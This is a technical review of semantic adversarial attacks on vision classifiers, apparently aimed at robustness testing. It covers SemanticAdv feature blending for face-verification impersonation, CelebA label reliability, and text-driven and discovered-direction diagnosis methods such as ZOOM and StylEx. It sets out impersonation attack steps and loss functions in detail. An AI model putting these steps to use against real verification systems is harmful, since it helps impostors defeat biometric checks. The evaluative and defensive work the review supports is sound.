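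The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) notes that StarGAN makes mostly local changes and always gives the same output for the same photograph and label. A tester who uses it to add glasses to a face therefore gets only one version and can't choose the frames. StarGAN v2 replaces the labels with style codes, which can produce several versions of the same edit.

### The two kinds of blending

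Qiu and colleagues mainly attacked face verification, in which a network determines whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the two embeddings are closer than a threshold $\kappa$. The attacker edits a photograph of one person until the network accepts it as a match for a specific other person.

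The simpler version blends the attribute values, with a single weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = G\big(x,\; \beta a + (1-\beta)a'\big)$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives the original face and at $\beta = 0$ the blond one. The full version blends the feature maps instead:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\beta \odot \mathrm{Enc}(x,a) + (1-\beta)\odot \mathrm{Enc}(x,a')\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a grid of weights with the same shape as the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry in the feature map is 0.2 for the original and 0.6 for the copy, the search can set it to any value in between, independently of the other entries.

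The search works as follows:

1. StarGAN doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly, so first adjust the input slightly until $G(x,a)$ looks like the real photograph.
2. Encode the adjusted photograph twice, once with the original attributes and once with one attribute changed.
3. Blend the two maps, decode the result, and measure the distance $d$ between its embedding and the stranger's.
4. Follow the gradient to new weights, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few hundred rounds.

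Step 4 requires white-box access. The weights minimise

$$\max\big(\kappa,\; d(x_{\text{adv}}, x_{\text{target}})\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)$$

The first term stops falling once the network accepts the pair. The second discourages the weights from jumping about between neighbouring positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta) = \sum_{h,w} \|\beta_{h+1,w} - \beta_{h,w}\|_2^2 + \sum_{h,w} \|\beta_{h,w+1} - \beta_{h,w}\|_2^2$$

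where $h$ and $w$ are the row and column. This term compares neighbouring positions within each channel and never one channel with another. It is zero whenever each channel uses one weight throughout, which still leaves as many free weights as there are channels.

### What blending the attribute values achieved

Qiu and colleagues took 1,280 people from CelebA and changed 17 attributes of each, one at a time. They set the threshold so that the network would wrongly accept one in a thousand pairs of different people. Blending the attribute values succeeded for one of the 1,280 people (0.08%).

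The plain copies' 0.08% success rate is about what one would expect with no attack, since a network that accepts one in a thousand pairs of strangers should accept one or two of 1,280 pairs. Qiu and colleagues also tried the edited copies without searching over $\beta$, and these succeeded 0.08% of the time too. On three other networks, the plain copies succeeded between 0.16% and 0.31% of the time, and they never succeeded at stricter thresholds.

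Blending feature maps is useful for testing the network because it causes errors far more often than giving people glasses, blond hair or pale skin, which almost never made the network confuse them with the chosen stranger. Blending worked best at the layer just before the decoder starts enlarging the feature maps, where it made the network fail for essentially everyone.

### Two readings of the difference

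The number of weights the search can adjust depends on the generator's width. The standard StarGAN has 256 channels at a quarter of the photograph's resolution, which for a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels would give 28 × 28 × 256, or 200,704 weights. Qiu and colleagues used a version twice as wide. Their diagram shows 512 channels at that layer, and their released code, *verification_attack.py*, sets 128 filters in the first layer instead of the standard 64.

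| What the search adjusts | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Attribute value | 1 |
| Pixels (112 × 112 × 3) | 37,632 |
| Feature-map weights (28 × 28 × 512) | 401,408 |

So the feature-map search can adjust more than ten times as many numbers as an attack on the pixels. These numbers can't all have independent effects, because the decoder outputs only 37,632 values, but there are still enough of them to hide a perturbation.

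The result can still be seen as an edit, because every entry of the blended map lies between its value for a real face and its value for the same face with blond hair. Where the two maps agree, the weights have no effect, so a search that starts from a hair edit should mostly change hair. Qiu and colleagues show examples in which the changes concentrate on the region of the edited attribute, while the Carlini-Wagner attack spreads its changes evenly over the face.

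On the other reading, the edit is a high-dimensional perturbation labelled "blond hair", and the attribute only sets where and how far the search may move. Both ends of the blend look like faces, but the points between them may not, because each entry in the feature map can be mixed in a different proportion. One channel can hold the blond version of a lock of hair while the next holds the black version, which happens in neither picture. The experiments favour this reading. The attack did no better than chance when all entries shared one weight, so its success depends on weights that differ across the map. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to "adding adversarial perturbations through interpolation".

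A control could separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of the search's freedom to change the features. It would run the same search after randomly flipping the sign of each entry in the difference between the two feature maps. The search could then change the same features by as much as before, but would no longer be moving towards blond hair. If it still succeeded for nearly everyone, the attribute would have contributed only that freedom. A second control would reduce the number of weights, first to one per position (784) and then to one for each of a few regions such as hair, skin and eyes. If the attack still worked with five weights, it would show something about how the classifier responds to hair or skin, which an attack that needs thousands probably doesn't.

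Qiu and colleagues ran a different control, StarGAN+CW, which edits the attribute with StarGAN and then adds ordinary Carlini-Wagner noise to the pixels. StarGAN+CW, feature blending, and Carlini-Wagner noise on the unedited photograph all succeeded 100% of the time against the network they were made for. They differed only on networks that the attack had not used, where StarGAN+CW succeeded 3.5% to 14.5% of the time and feature blending 10.8% to 23.6%. On Face++, a commercial verification service, plain Carlini-Wagner noise succeeded 37% of the time, StarGAN+CW 47%, and feature blending 68%. The images in the Face++ test were all made for a much stricter threshold than the one the test used.

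This shows that SemanticAdv is more than pixel noise added to an edit. It doesn't show that the attribute matters, because SemanticAdv's perturbation also passes through the decoder, which learnt to draw faces and probably makes the perturbation smoother and more face-like. That alone might help it fool other networks. In the same test, a pixel attack designed to transfer got 56% on Face++ without editing any attribute. The sign-flipping control would keep the decoder's effect on the perturbation but remove the attribute, while StarGAN+CW keeps the attribute edit but adds its perturbation after the decoder.

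### Why attribute values worked on the female/male classifier

Joshi and colleagues had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 52% by adjusting a single glasses value, but the same idea failed here. Qiu and colleagues call blending in attribute space less flexible and less effective, though most of the difference in results probably comes from the task.

Any error is enough to fool a classifier with two labels, and a large share of all faces lie on the other side of its single boundary. As the glasses value rises, the classifier's score moves along a line and has only that boundary to cross. Impersonating a particular person requires moving the face's embedding close to that person's, into a region so small that only one stranger in a thousand falls inside it. Changing one attribute, such as adding glasses, moves the embedding along a short curve, and there is no reason for that curve to lead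 to the chosen person.

Two other differences made Joshi and colleagues' task easier. Their Fader attribute values could go far outside the training range, whereas Qiu and colleagues stayed between the original value and the changed one. Some of Joshi and colleagues' edits, such as those to age and nose shape, may also have changed a face's apparent gender, but no CelebA attribute makes a face look more like a particular stranger.

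A closer comparison would test whether an edit stops the network from recognising the same person. Any sufficiently large move would then count, as it did for the female/male classifier. This is also the failure a user with new glasses would encounter. The released script has an untargeted mode for this test.

### Counting success over 17 tries

In the comparison between attribute values and feature maps, Qiu and colleagues count a person as a success if any of the 17 edits works. This can make a weak attack look strong. If each edit had a 5% chance and the tries were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

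$$1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 0.58$$

A method that fails 19 times out of 20 would then have a reported success rate of 58%.

The supplement to the paper gives two further counts, the average over single edits and the share of people for whom all 17 worked. For the network in the main comparison, they were:

| Wrongly accepted pairs of strangers | Any of 17 edits works | Average single edit | All 17 edits work |
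|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 100% | 97.4% | 79.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 76.6% | 19.8% |

At the loosest threshold, the counting rule hardly matters because nearly every individual edit succeeded. The central result therefore holds, and blending the attribute values failed even with 17 tries. At the strictest threshold, almost one edit in four failed, which the first column doesn't show. The Carlini-Wagner attack also scored 100% at every threshold, with only one try per person, so calling the two equally successful overstates SemanticAdv's success.

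The tries are far from independent, though. If each edit had an independent 76.6% chance of working, all 17 would work for about 1% of people, but they worked for 19.8%. Some pairs of people are evidently easier to confuse than others, whatever the edit. Repeated tries therefore add less than the formula suggests, and how much less can only be seen from the single-edit rate.

The any-of-17 rule also applies to the 0.08% figure for plain edited copies, but not to the results for individual attributes, where each edit has to succeed by itself.

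### Which attributes worked best

At the loosest threshold, editing any one of the attributes succeeded almost 100% of the time. At the strictest, opening the mouth slightly and arching the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while the success rates for pale skin and glasses fell much less. Qiu and colleagues conclude that these networks handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour or the whole face.

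The second reading is simpler. Pale skin changes the feature map over the whole face, so the blending weights can affect a large area, while an arched eyebrow changes it in only a few places. The ranking may then reflect how much StarGAN's edit allows the weights to change and have little to do with the network under test. Glasses fit this explanation better than the other one because they are a local shape but change the features strongly.

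A second experiment supports this. Qiu and colleagues attacked a network that marks 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, and tried to make it report the eyes as rotated by 90 degrees. The error between its output and this target started at 28.0. Adding glasses reduced the error to 8.6 and pale skin to 10.7, but smiling reduced it only to 19.2 and arched eyebrows to 23.4. This network has a different task and measures local shape, yet the order is much the same. The two rankings would probably differ more if they reflected what each network had learnt.

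A tester could check this by dividing each attribute's success rate by the size of the change between the two feature maps, or more simply by allowing the same amount of change for every attribute. Until someone does, a high success rate for pale skin is poor evidence that a recognition network is unreliable for pale people. The plain pale-skin edits, which almost never succeeded, are much more direct evidence on that question.

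### Realism and adversarial training

Qiu and colleagues ran nearly the same two-second comparison with original photographs as the AdvGAN study. People chose the SemanticAdv image over the original 39.1% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner image 30.3% of the time. Both sets of images were made for a threshold stricter than one wrong acceptance in 10,000, which makes the changes visible. People chose SemanticAdv images made for the loosest threshold 45.4% of the time.

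So the feature-map images look better than pixel noise with a similar effect, though people still notice something wrong. Participants didn't say whether the hair looked blond or whether the face had started to look like the stranger's. Resemblance to the stranger would matter at the strict threshold, where the image's embedding has to be much closer to the stranger's.

Adversarial training seemed to help little against SemanticAdv. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to identify ten celebrities and defended it against projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ bound of 8 out of 255. Its accuracy was 86.7% on unaltered photographs, 46.7% under projected gradient descent and 10% under SemanticAdv. These percentages fit a test set of about 30 photographs, which would mean 26, 14 and 3 correct answers.

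Projected gradient descent also had to stay within the pixel bound that the network had trained on, while SemanticAdv had no pixel bound. Qiu and colleagues say that they count the best of 17 edits when they compare SemanticAdv with pixel attacks. If they did so here, and if the tries were independent, a 12% success rate per edit would be enough to reduce the number of correct answers from 26 to 3. The tries in the verification test were correlated, so the real rate was probably higher, but comparing 10% with 46.7% still overstates how much stronger a single edit is. Even so, a defence trained on small pixel changes plausibly gives weak protection against larger ones, as Song and colleagues had found for latent search.

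### Street scenes

The method doesn't need a list of attributes. For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues used a generator that produces a photograph from a map labelling each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They inserted a car next to a pedestrian in the map, encoded the old and new maps, and blended the two encodings as before. The network under attack labelled each pixel of a photograph, and the attack tried to make it output a chosen wrong map. The attack searched over 16 × 16 × 1,024, or 262,144, weights.

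The reported success rate of 83.8%, give or take 11.2 points, is the share of pixels that received the label the attacker wanted, so it can't be compared with the success rates for faces. If the attacker's target map differs from the true one on a tenth of the pixels, the attack would score 90% even against a network that labelled every pixel correctly. Counting only the pixels whose label was supposed to change would be more useful.

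### Keeping the error tied to the attribute

Feature blending would very likely produce errors in the female/male classifier for every attribute on the list. To find out whether "glasses" describes an error, the tester should first run the classifier on the plain edited copy. If the classifier gets that copy wrong, no blending is needed. If it gets the copy right but the blend wrong, the tester can replace all the blending weights with their average, decode again, and check whether the error remains. If the error disappears, it depended on the pattern of the weights, and the tester should classify it with the pixel perturbations.

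Two later papers modify this method. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) keeps StarGAN's feature space but first predicts which attributes matter most for each photograph, instead of changing attributes indiscriminately. This should reduce the number of tries, but it leaves the weights as unconstrained as before. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Perez, 2023) restricts the search to named directions in StyleGAN's latent space and limits each move so that the person should stay recognisable. This search has only a few numbers to adjust, and when it finds an error, the names of the directions describe fairly well what changed.

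## Which attributes can be varied: annotated labels, text descriptions and discovered directions

A tester who suspects that headscarves confuse the female/male classifier can't check this with a StarGAN, AttGAN or Fader Network trained on CelebA. These generators learn their edits from labels, and CelebA has no label for headscarves. Some later methods instead let the tester describe an attribute in words. Others look for changes that affect the classifier, and people or another network then name those changes.

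### Why the generator needs labels

In AttGAN and StarGAN, an attribute classifier $C$ checks whether an edited face has the requested attributes. It learns to do this from labelled photographs, typically by minimising

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[a_j\log C_j(x) + (1-a_j)\log\big(1-C_j(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attributes, and $a_j$ is 1 if the annotators marked attribute $j$ as present in photograph $x$ and 0 if they marked it as absent. $C_j(x)$ is the probability $C$ assigns to attribute $j$ being present. An attribute without labels has no term in the sum, so $C$ can't learn to recognise it, and training doesn't reward the generator for adding it. A Fader Network's discriminator needs labels for the same reason.

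Adding an attribute therefore means labelling the photographs again and retraining the generator. *Fairness GAN* (2018) describes a shortcut for skin tone: labelling one photograph of each of CelebA's 10,177 celebrities by hand and copying the label to that person's other photographs. This wouldn't work for headscarves, which the same woman may wear in one picture and not in the next. Even correcting an existing label is a lot of work. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues labelled 60,858 photographs by hand to correct a single attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open.

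### CelebA's forty attributes

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, introduced CelebA, which labels each photograph with forty yes-or-no attributes. They credit the labels to "a professional labeling company", but don't explain who chose the attributes or what instructions the annotators received. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, from emails with one of CelebA's creators, that the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who had three months to do the work. The paper estimates that each of them must have labelled about 70 photographs an hour, even working eight hours every day. That would be right only if about a dozen people labelled each photograph, because 202,599 photographs shared among 50 people over 90 such days comes to fewer than six an hour per person.

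Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs to find out how consistently people can apply these labels. The table lists all forty attributes from least to most disagreement.

| Photographs on which the two disagreed | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | glasses (3), hat, goatee, mouth slightly open, bald, moustache, male, necktie, no beard, grey hair, necklace, earrings |
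| 51 to 149 | double chin, blond hair, sideburns, chubby, five o'clock shadow, blurry, lipstick, smiling |
| 150 or more | bangs, bushy eyebrows, young, receding hairline, heavy makeup, big lips, rosy cheeks, black hair, pale skin (237), brown hair, bags under eyes, big nose, wavy hair, straight hair, attractive, narrow eyes, arched eyebrows, oval face, pointy nose (490), high cheekbones (512) |

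All three disagreements about glasses involved glasses pushed up onto the head. Most disagreements about hats were over whether a scarf or visor counts. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives black hair as an example of CelebA's more objective attributes, but the two annotators disagreed about it on 232 photographs.

CelebA's own labels are more consistent than this for some attributes. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of pictures that show the same face from the same photograph, and compared the original labels. The labels for high cheekbones differed in only 343 pairs, although the two new annotators had agreed no more often than chance. The labels for pointy noses differed in 860 pairs. The company's workers may have followed a shared rule, or one worker may have labelled all the pictures of a given celebrity. Either way, a tester who doesn't know the rule can't be sure what a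 "high cheekbones" edit is supposed to change.

Consistent labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 photographs for each value of the twelve attributes in the table's first row. They found that 3% of the "yes" labels for glasses were wrong, compared with 43% for baldness and 57% for goatees. For a slightly open mouth, about 2% of the "yes" labels and 21% of the "no" labels were wrong (the paper's abstract swaps these figures). Some of these apparent errors may come from the check itself, because Wu and colleagues looked only at cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen a necklace or tie lower in the photograph.

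A generator learns whatever the photographs marked "yes" have in common. If more than half of the "goatee" photographs show stubble or a bare chin, the edit may add only a shadow, and "goatee" would poorly describe what caused any resulting error. Joshi and colleagues used the most reliable label in CelebA for their glasses edits, but one of the least reliable for their nose edits, which fooled the classifier most often.

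The forty attributes also leave out a lot, including ethnicity, lighting, the angle of the head and every skin tone except pale. One remedy is to collect more labels, though a longer list still contains only the attributes its makers thought of. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) describe *MAAD-Face*, a set of face photographs with 15 times as many annotations as CelebA, and judge those annotations to be of higher quality.

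Testers usually have to shorten the list as well. Qiu and colleagues kept 17 attributes, which they call identity-preserving because they mainly concern facial expression and hair colour. They were testing face verification, where an edit that changed someone's nose might make that person really look like someone else, and it would then be hard to say that the network had made a mistake. Their inclusion of pale skin is debatable. Someone testing the female/male classifier would need a different selection, without beards, lipstick or heavy makeup, because these could change how people label the face.

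### Combinations that single edits miss

Qiu and colleagues edited one attribute at a time. Seventeen on-or-off attributes give $2^{17}$, or 131,072, combinations, and single edits reach only 17 of them. Many of the rest are impossible, such as hair that is both black and blond, but some could cause errors that single edits miss. Suppose the classifier relies on the eyebrows and the area around the eyes, and either is enough. Bangs hide the eyebrows and glasses hide the eyes, so the classifier might be correct when a woman has one of them but fail when she has both.

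Testing every pair of attributes would take another 136 images per face, which is feasible. For larger combinations, a search can adjust all the values at once. Joshi and colleagues did this with up to six attributes, but their AttGAN results showed that such a search can miss errors that random sampling finds.

The generator also has little training data for many combinations. CelebA averages about one and a half photographs for each of the 131,072 combinations, and since common combinations account for most of the photographs, many others must have none. A classifier is likely to fail on unusual combinations, but the generator has to extrapolate what those faces should look like.

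### How entanglement hides the cause of an error

An edit to one attribute usually changes others, and the tester may then blame the wrong one. Let $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be the properties that a person could see in the face, such as wrinkles, glasses and hair length. For a small edit, the classifier's score changes by roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score} \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{score}}{\partial b_k}\,\Delta b_k$$

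Suppose a tester asks for an older face, and the edit adds wrinkles, which don't affect the classifier's score, and faint glasses, which lower it by 2. The tester wrongly concludes that age lowers the score by 2 and retrains the classifier on photographs of older women. The error remains unless many of those women wear glasses.

The side effects can also differ from face to face. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) found a direction in StyleGAN's latent space that affected a female/male classifier. Moving along it changed how bald the men were and how long the women's hair was, so they named the attribute "bald or hair length". Someone who had looked only at the men would have called it baldness, and would then have found no photographs of bald women to test the idea on.

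Looking at the edited images catches obvious side effects. A more careful tester has people rate every edited face for all the attributes that might matter, as some of the bias studies did. The tester then compares faces on which the requested attribute changed but the suspected side effect did not occur.

### Whether labels limit street scenes as well

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, criticise earlier methods, including those of Joshi and of Qiu, because their editing is "limited within the dataset's annotated labels". This is plainly true for faces but only partly true for the street scenes, which Qiu and colleagues edited by changing a map of pixel classes.

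The tester can redraw that map in many ways. When Qiu and colleagues added a car beside a pedestrian, the network under test missed the pedestrian. In another scene with an added car, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. No annotator had to label "car next to pedestrian", because the map determines the arrangement. The classes are still fixed, so a tester can't insert an object that has no class. A map that records only each pixel's class also provides no way to specify rain, low sun or a dirty windscreen.

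Labelling every pixel in an image also takes far more work than labelling forty attributes of a face. SemanticAdv blends feature maps after the edit, so neither example proves that the car caused the mistake.

### Describing the attribute in words

Luo and colleagues replace the labels with text. Their method, which they call ZOOM, uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learnt from captioned pictures to turn an image and a matching text into similar lists of numbers, or embeddings. ZOOM also needs a StyleGAN, whose layers are controlled by numbers called style channels. For faces, Luo and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs. The search works as follows:

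1. Subtract CLIP's embedding of "a face" from its embedding of "a face with eyeglasses". The difference, $\Delta t$, represents the attribute.
2. Multiply $\Delta t$ by a matrix that converts it into a change to the style channels, $\Delta s$, and discard the channels that hardly change. The matrix comes from changing each channel in turn and measuring the effect on the image's CLIP embedding, which has to be done only once for each generator.
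3. Do the same for every other phrase on the tester's list. Then draw a random style vector $s$, generate the face $x = G(s)$, and generate an edited version with a strength $w_i$ for each attribute:

$$\hat x = G\Big(s + \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\Delta s_i}{\|\Delta s_i\|}\Big)$$

4. Follow the gradient to new strengths, keep each one between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ so that the face doesn't fall apart, and repeat.

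The strengths minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first loss term falls as $f(\hat x)$ approaches $1 - f(x)$, the opposite of the classifier's original answer. The second keeps the edited image structurally similar to the original. The third uses CLIP to check that the property under test hasn't changed. For a glasses classifier, it prevents the search from adding or removing glasses. Like the other gradient searches, ZOOM needs white-box access to the classifier.

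To compare attributes, Luo and colleagues run the search with one attribute at a time and average the change in the classifier's output over many faces:

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|f(x) - f(\hat x_i)\big|$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the face after the search has adjusted only attribute $i$. A high $h_i$ means that the classifier is sensitive to the attribute, but not necessarily that it is wrong. A cat/dog classifier was very sensitive to vertical pupils, which cats have and dogs don't, so relying on them is probably legitimate. Bushy eyebrows had the largest effect on a glasses classifier, which is more suspicious. Luo and colleagues also rescale the scores before plotting them, so the bars show which attributes matter most to one classifier but can't be compared across classifiers.

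The search changes more of a classifier's answers when it adjusts several attributes together. With five attributes, it reversed an age classifier's answer on 62% of faces. Adding beards to the set of attributes raised this to 72%, smiling to 87% and lipstick to 91%. For a classifier of big lips, though, adding lipstick lowered the rate from 96% to 94%. The optimiser evidently failed to find the best edit, as in Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN tests.

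The optimiser also affects realism. Ordinary gradient steps reversed the age classifier's answer on 67% of faces. Steps that used only the sign of the gradient reversed it on 50%, but left the faces much more like the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary steps.

### Testing the method on deliberately biased classifiers

Nobody knows which attributes an ordinary classifier relies on, so Luo and colleagues trained classifiers with a known bias. They trained one to recognise age from 10,000 CelebA photographs of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without bangs, and only 100 each of young people without bangs and older people with them. It could classify these photographs almost perfectly using bangs alone. ZOOM gave bangs the highest sensitivity score, and it also identified the planted attribute in the other classifiers biased in this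 way.

They then repeated the analysis with an AttGAN they had trained on 15 of CelebA's labels. This version also ranked bangs first, and gave the remaining attributes lower scores than ZOOM did. Luo and colleagues suggest that labels help AttGAN separate attributes better than StyleGAN does. If so, a tester who switches from labels to text can test more attributes but will find it harder to tell which one caused an error.

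The test was easy because bangs and youth went together in 99% of the training photographs, and bangs were on the list of attributes that ZOOM had to rank. Leaving bangs off the list would be more informative. Some entangled attribute, perhaps hair colour, might then get the highest score, and the tester would have no warning that the real cause was missing. A weaker bias, with the two attributes agreeing in 60% or 70% of photographs, would also probably be more realistic.

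### Retraining on the edited faces

Luo and colleagues also used the edited faces as training data. In each round, they generated new faces that misled the current classifier and trained it to classify each one as it had classified the original. They then ran the search again on 10,000 faces and counted how often the classifier's answer stayed the same.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy on CelebA | Kept its answer after 25 search steps | After 100 steps |
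|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | ordinary | 86.10% | 19.54% | 9.04% |
| Age | with edited faces | 86.29% | 97.36% | 95.65% |
| Big lips | ordinary | 74.36% | 14.12% | 5.93% |
| Big lips | with edited faces | 75.39% | 99.19% | 88.91% |

The retrained classifiers were far harder to mislead and no less accurate. Accuracy on age rose by about 38 photographs in a test set of 20,000, which is too few to count as an improvement. The tests of resistance used the same kind of edit as the retraining, so they don't show that the classifiers would resist changes to attributes outside the list, or changes to the same attributes made by another generator.

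The big-lips result is weaker than it looks. About 70% of the photographs in Wu and colleagues' sample of duplicates are labelled "no" for this attribute, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be about 70% accurate. One that is 75% accurate has learnt little about lips, so the consistency of its predictions when images are edited is of little use. Training it to repeat its earlier predictions also preserves any mistakes in them.

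### What text-based editing still requires

First, someone has to think of the attribute. ZOOM can check headscarves if the tester types the word, but won't suggest it.

The generator must also be able to produce the attribute. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their StyleGAN has difficulty with images unlike its training photographs. If few people in FFHQ wear headscarves, the edit may produce long dark hair or a hood instead. The classifier would then be responding to the hair or hood, and a low sensitivity score would not be evidence that it handles headscarves well. Testing a classifier of X-rays or street signs requires a different generator.

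Everything else depends on CLIP, which Luo and colleagues say they assume is free of bias and covers all relevant attributes. This is a strong assumption about a network that learnt from captioned pictures. If most of its pictures of lipstick showed women, the lipstick direction may make a face more feminine in general. The third loss is supposed to catch this, but it relies on CLIP too. Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to measure whether their edits changed only the intended attribute. By this measure they mostly did, but an association that CLIP had learnt could affect both the edit and the measurement. Luo and colleagues found that rewording a prompt made little difference. Scores for the age classifier were similar with phrases such as "a picture of a person with" the attribute.

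The best independent evidence on whether edits preserve the true label is a small user study with 34 participants. They agreed that the edited image still had its original label 91% to 94% of the time for faces and 88% to 90% for cats and dogs, so roughly one edit in ten may have changed the true label.

### Finding the direction first and naming it afterwards

A tester who doesn't know what to look for can reverse the order. Li and Xu look for a direction $w$ in latent space along which the classifier's answer changes as much as possible. They take a random latent vector $z$, move it along $w$ in $N$ steps $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, and minimise

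$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|f(G(z+\alpha_{i+1}w)) - f(G(z+\alpha_i w))\big|$$

where $w$ has length 1. By itself, this would turn women into men, since nothing changes a female/male classifier's answer more. A second loss therefore penalises any overlap between $w$ and the direction for gender, and between $w$ and the directions of biases that the tester already knows about. (As printed, it is a plain sum of dot products, which would reward a direction exactly opposite to gender, so it presumably needs absolute values.) Learning those directions takes labels, but the bias that the tester is looking for needs none.

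After Li and Xu excluded age, glasses, smiling and the angle of the head, the search found lighting as well as the direction for baldness and hair length. It also found that other classifiers' answers depended on attributes few people would have listed in advance: the shade of a cat's fur, the number of beds in a bedroom and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower.

The numerical results on faces are less convincing. Li and Xu compared each direction they found with a reference direction for an attribute that appeared to bias the classifier, such as the angle of the head. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.06 for the classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for one trained on FFHQ. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.035, ignoring sign, so the CelebA result is barely better than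 chance. The FFHQ result is the mean of 0.28 with one generator and 0.06 with another. But a classifier can have several biases, so a direction that doesn't match the reference may still correspond to a real bias.

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) train a new StyleGAN for each classifier. Their method, StylEx, gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input and adds a loss that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and reconstructed images, so that the generator keeps the details that matter to the classifier. To find attributes, they change each style channel in both directions and pick the channel and direction that raise the score for a chosen class most on average. They then set aside the images whose score this change raises substantially and repeat the search with the rest.

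People then watch animations of each change and describe it. For the strongest channel in an age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses". For all but one of the channels tested, the descriptions all shared at least one word. When an earlier method chose the channels, this was true of fewer than half. So these directions usually correspond to something people can name.

Lang and colleagues also measured how often changing up to ten channels reversed the classifier's answer, with and without the special training:

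| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN | StyleGAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The extra training makes almost no difference for faces, so someone testing the female/male classifier could use an existing StyleGAN. But it is essential for retinal images, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes.

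StylEx is meant to explain what a classifier uses, and it has no loss to preserve the true label. These reversals therefore aren't error rates, and Lang and colleagues don't present them as such. The changes StylEx found for diseased leaves and retinas match known signs of disease, so a good classifier should have changed its answer. For a face classifier, someone still has to decide whether a channel changes gender itself or something that shouldn't affect the answer.

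### Letting a language model propose the names

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), from much the same group as ZOOM, automates the naming. The method starts with several random changes to the style channels and adjusts them until they mislead the classifier. For each face, it updates only the change that works best, which encourages the others to specialise in different failures. As in ZOOM, further losses preserve the image's structure and the label CLIP assigns to it. Another loss keeps the change small. Wang, Li and colleagues also run the search in a diffusion model, so that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one generator.

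Next, a language model lists attributes that might apply to the kind of image under test. CLIP embeds each face before and after the change, and the difference between the two embeddings is compared with the difference that each attribute makes to a sentence:

$$\mathrm{score}(a_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle \mathrm{CLIP}(\hat x) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x),\; \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{"face, } a_i\text{"}) - \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{"face"})\big\rangle$$

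The diagnosis consists of the attributes with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues reduce the score of any candidate that resembles one already chosen, to avoid a list of synonyms.

ZOOM can't search for an attribute if the word for it is missing. Here a missing word affects only the description, because the images already exist when the language model supplies its list. If headscarves cause errors but aren't on the list, the tester may get pictures of women in headscarves captioned "hat". Some word always ranks first, even if none fits well, so the tester should check the score and the pictures as well as the word. Changes that are hard to put into words, such as the layout of a conference room, are the most likely to get a misleading name.

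A tester with enough time can first search for directions to get ideas, then enter the most plausible ones into ZOOM as phrases to see which has the largest effect. For headscarves, the tester already has the idea and can begin with the phrase. If the first few dozen edited faces don't show recognisable headscarves, the tester will need real photographs of women wearing them.

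## Choosing between a GAN and a diffusion model

A tester whose StyleGAN can't produce a recognisable headscarf could try a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which is more likely to succeed because it was trained on a large and varied collection of captioned pictures. However, it takes much longer to make each image, and passing the classifier's gradients back through it is harder.

### Where the classifier's signal enters

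To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to real images in varying amounts. At noise level $t$, an image $x_0$ becomes $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises to its maximum, $T$. A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts until the image is clean. The attacks below use 10 to 50 such steps. The network can also take a condition, such as a class label or a text prompt, which steers the result. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

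The classifier can influence every step. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, leave the trained diffusion model unchanged and add a small push after each ordinary denoising step:

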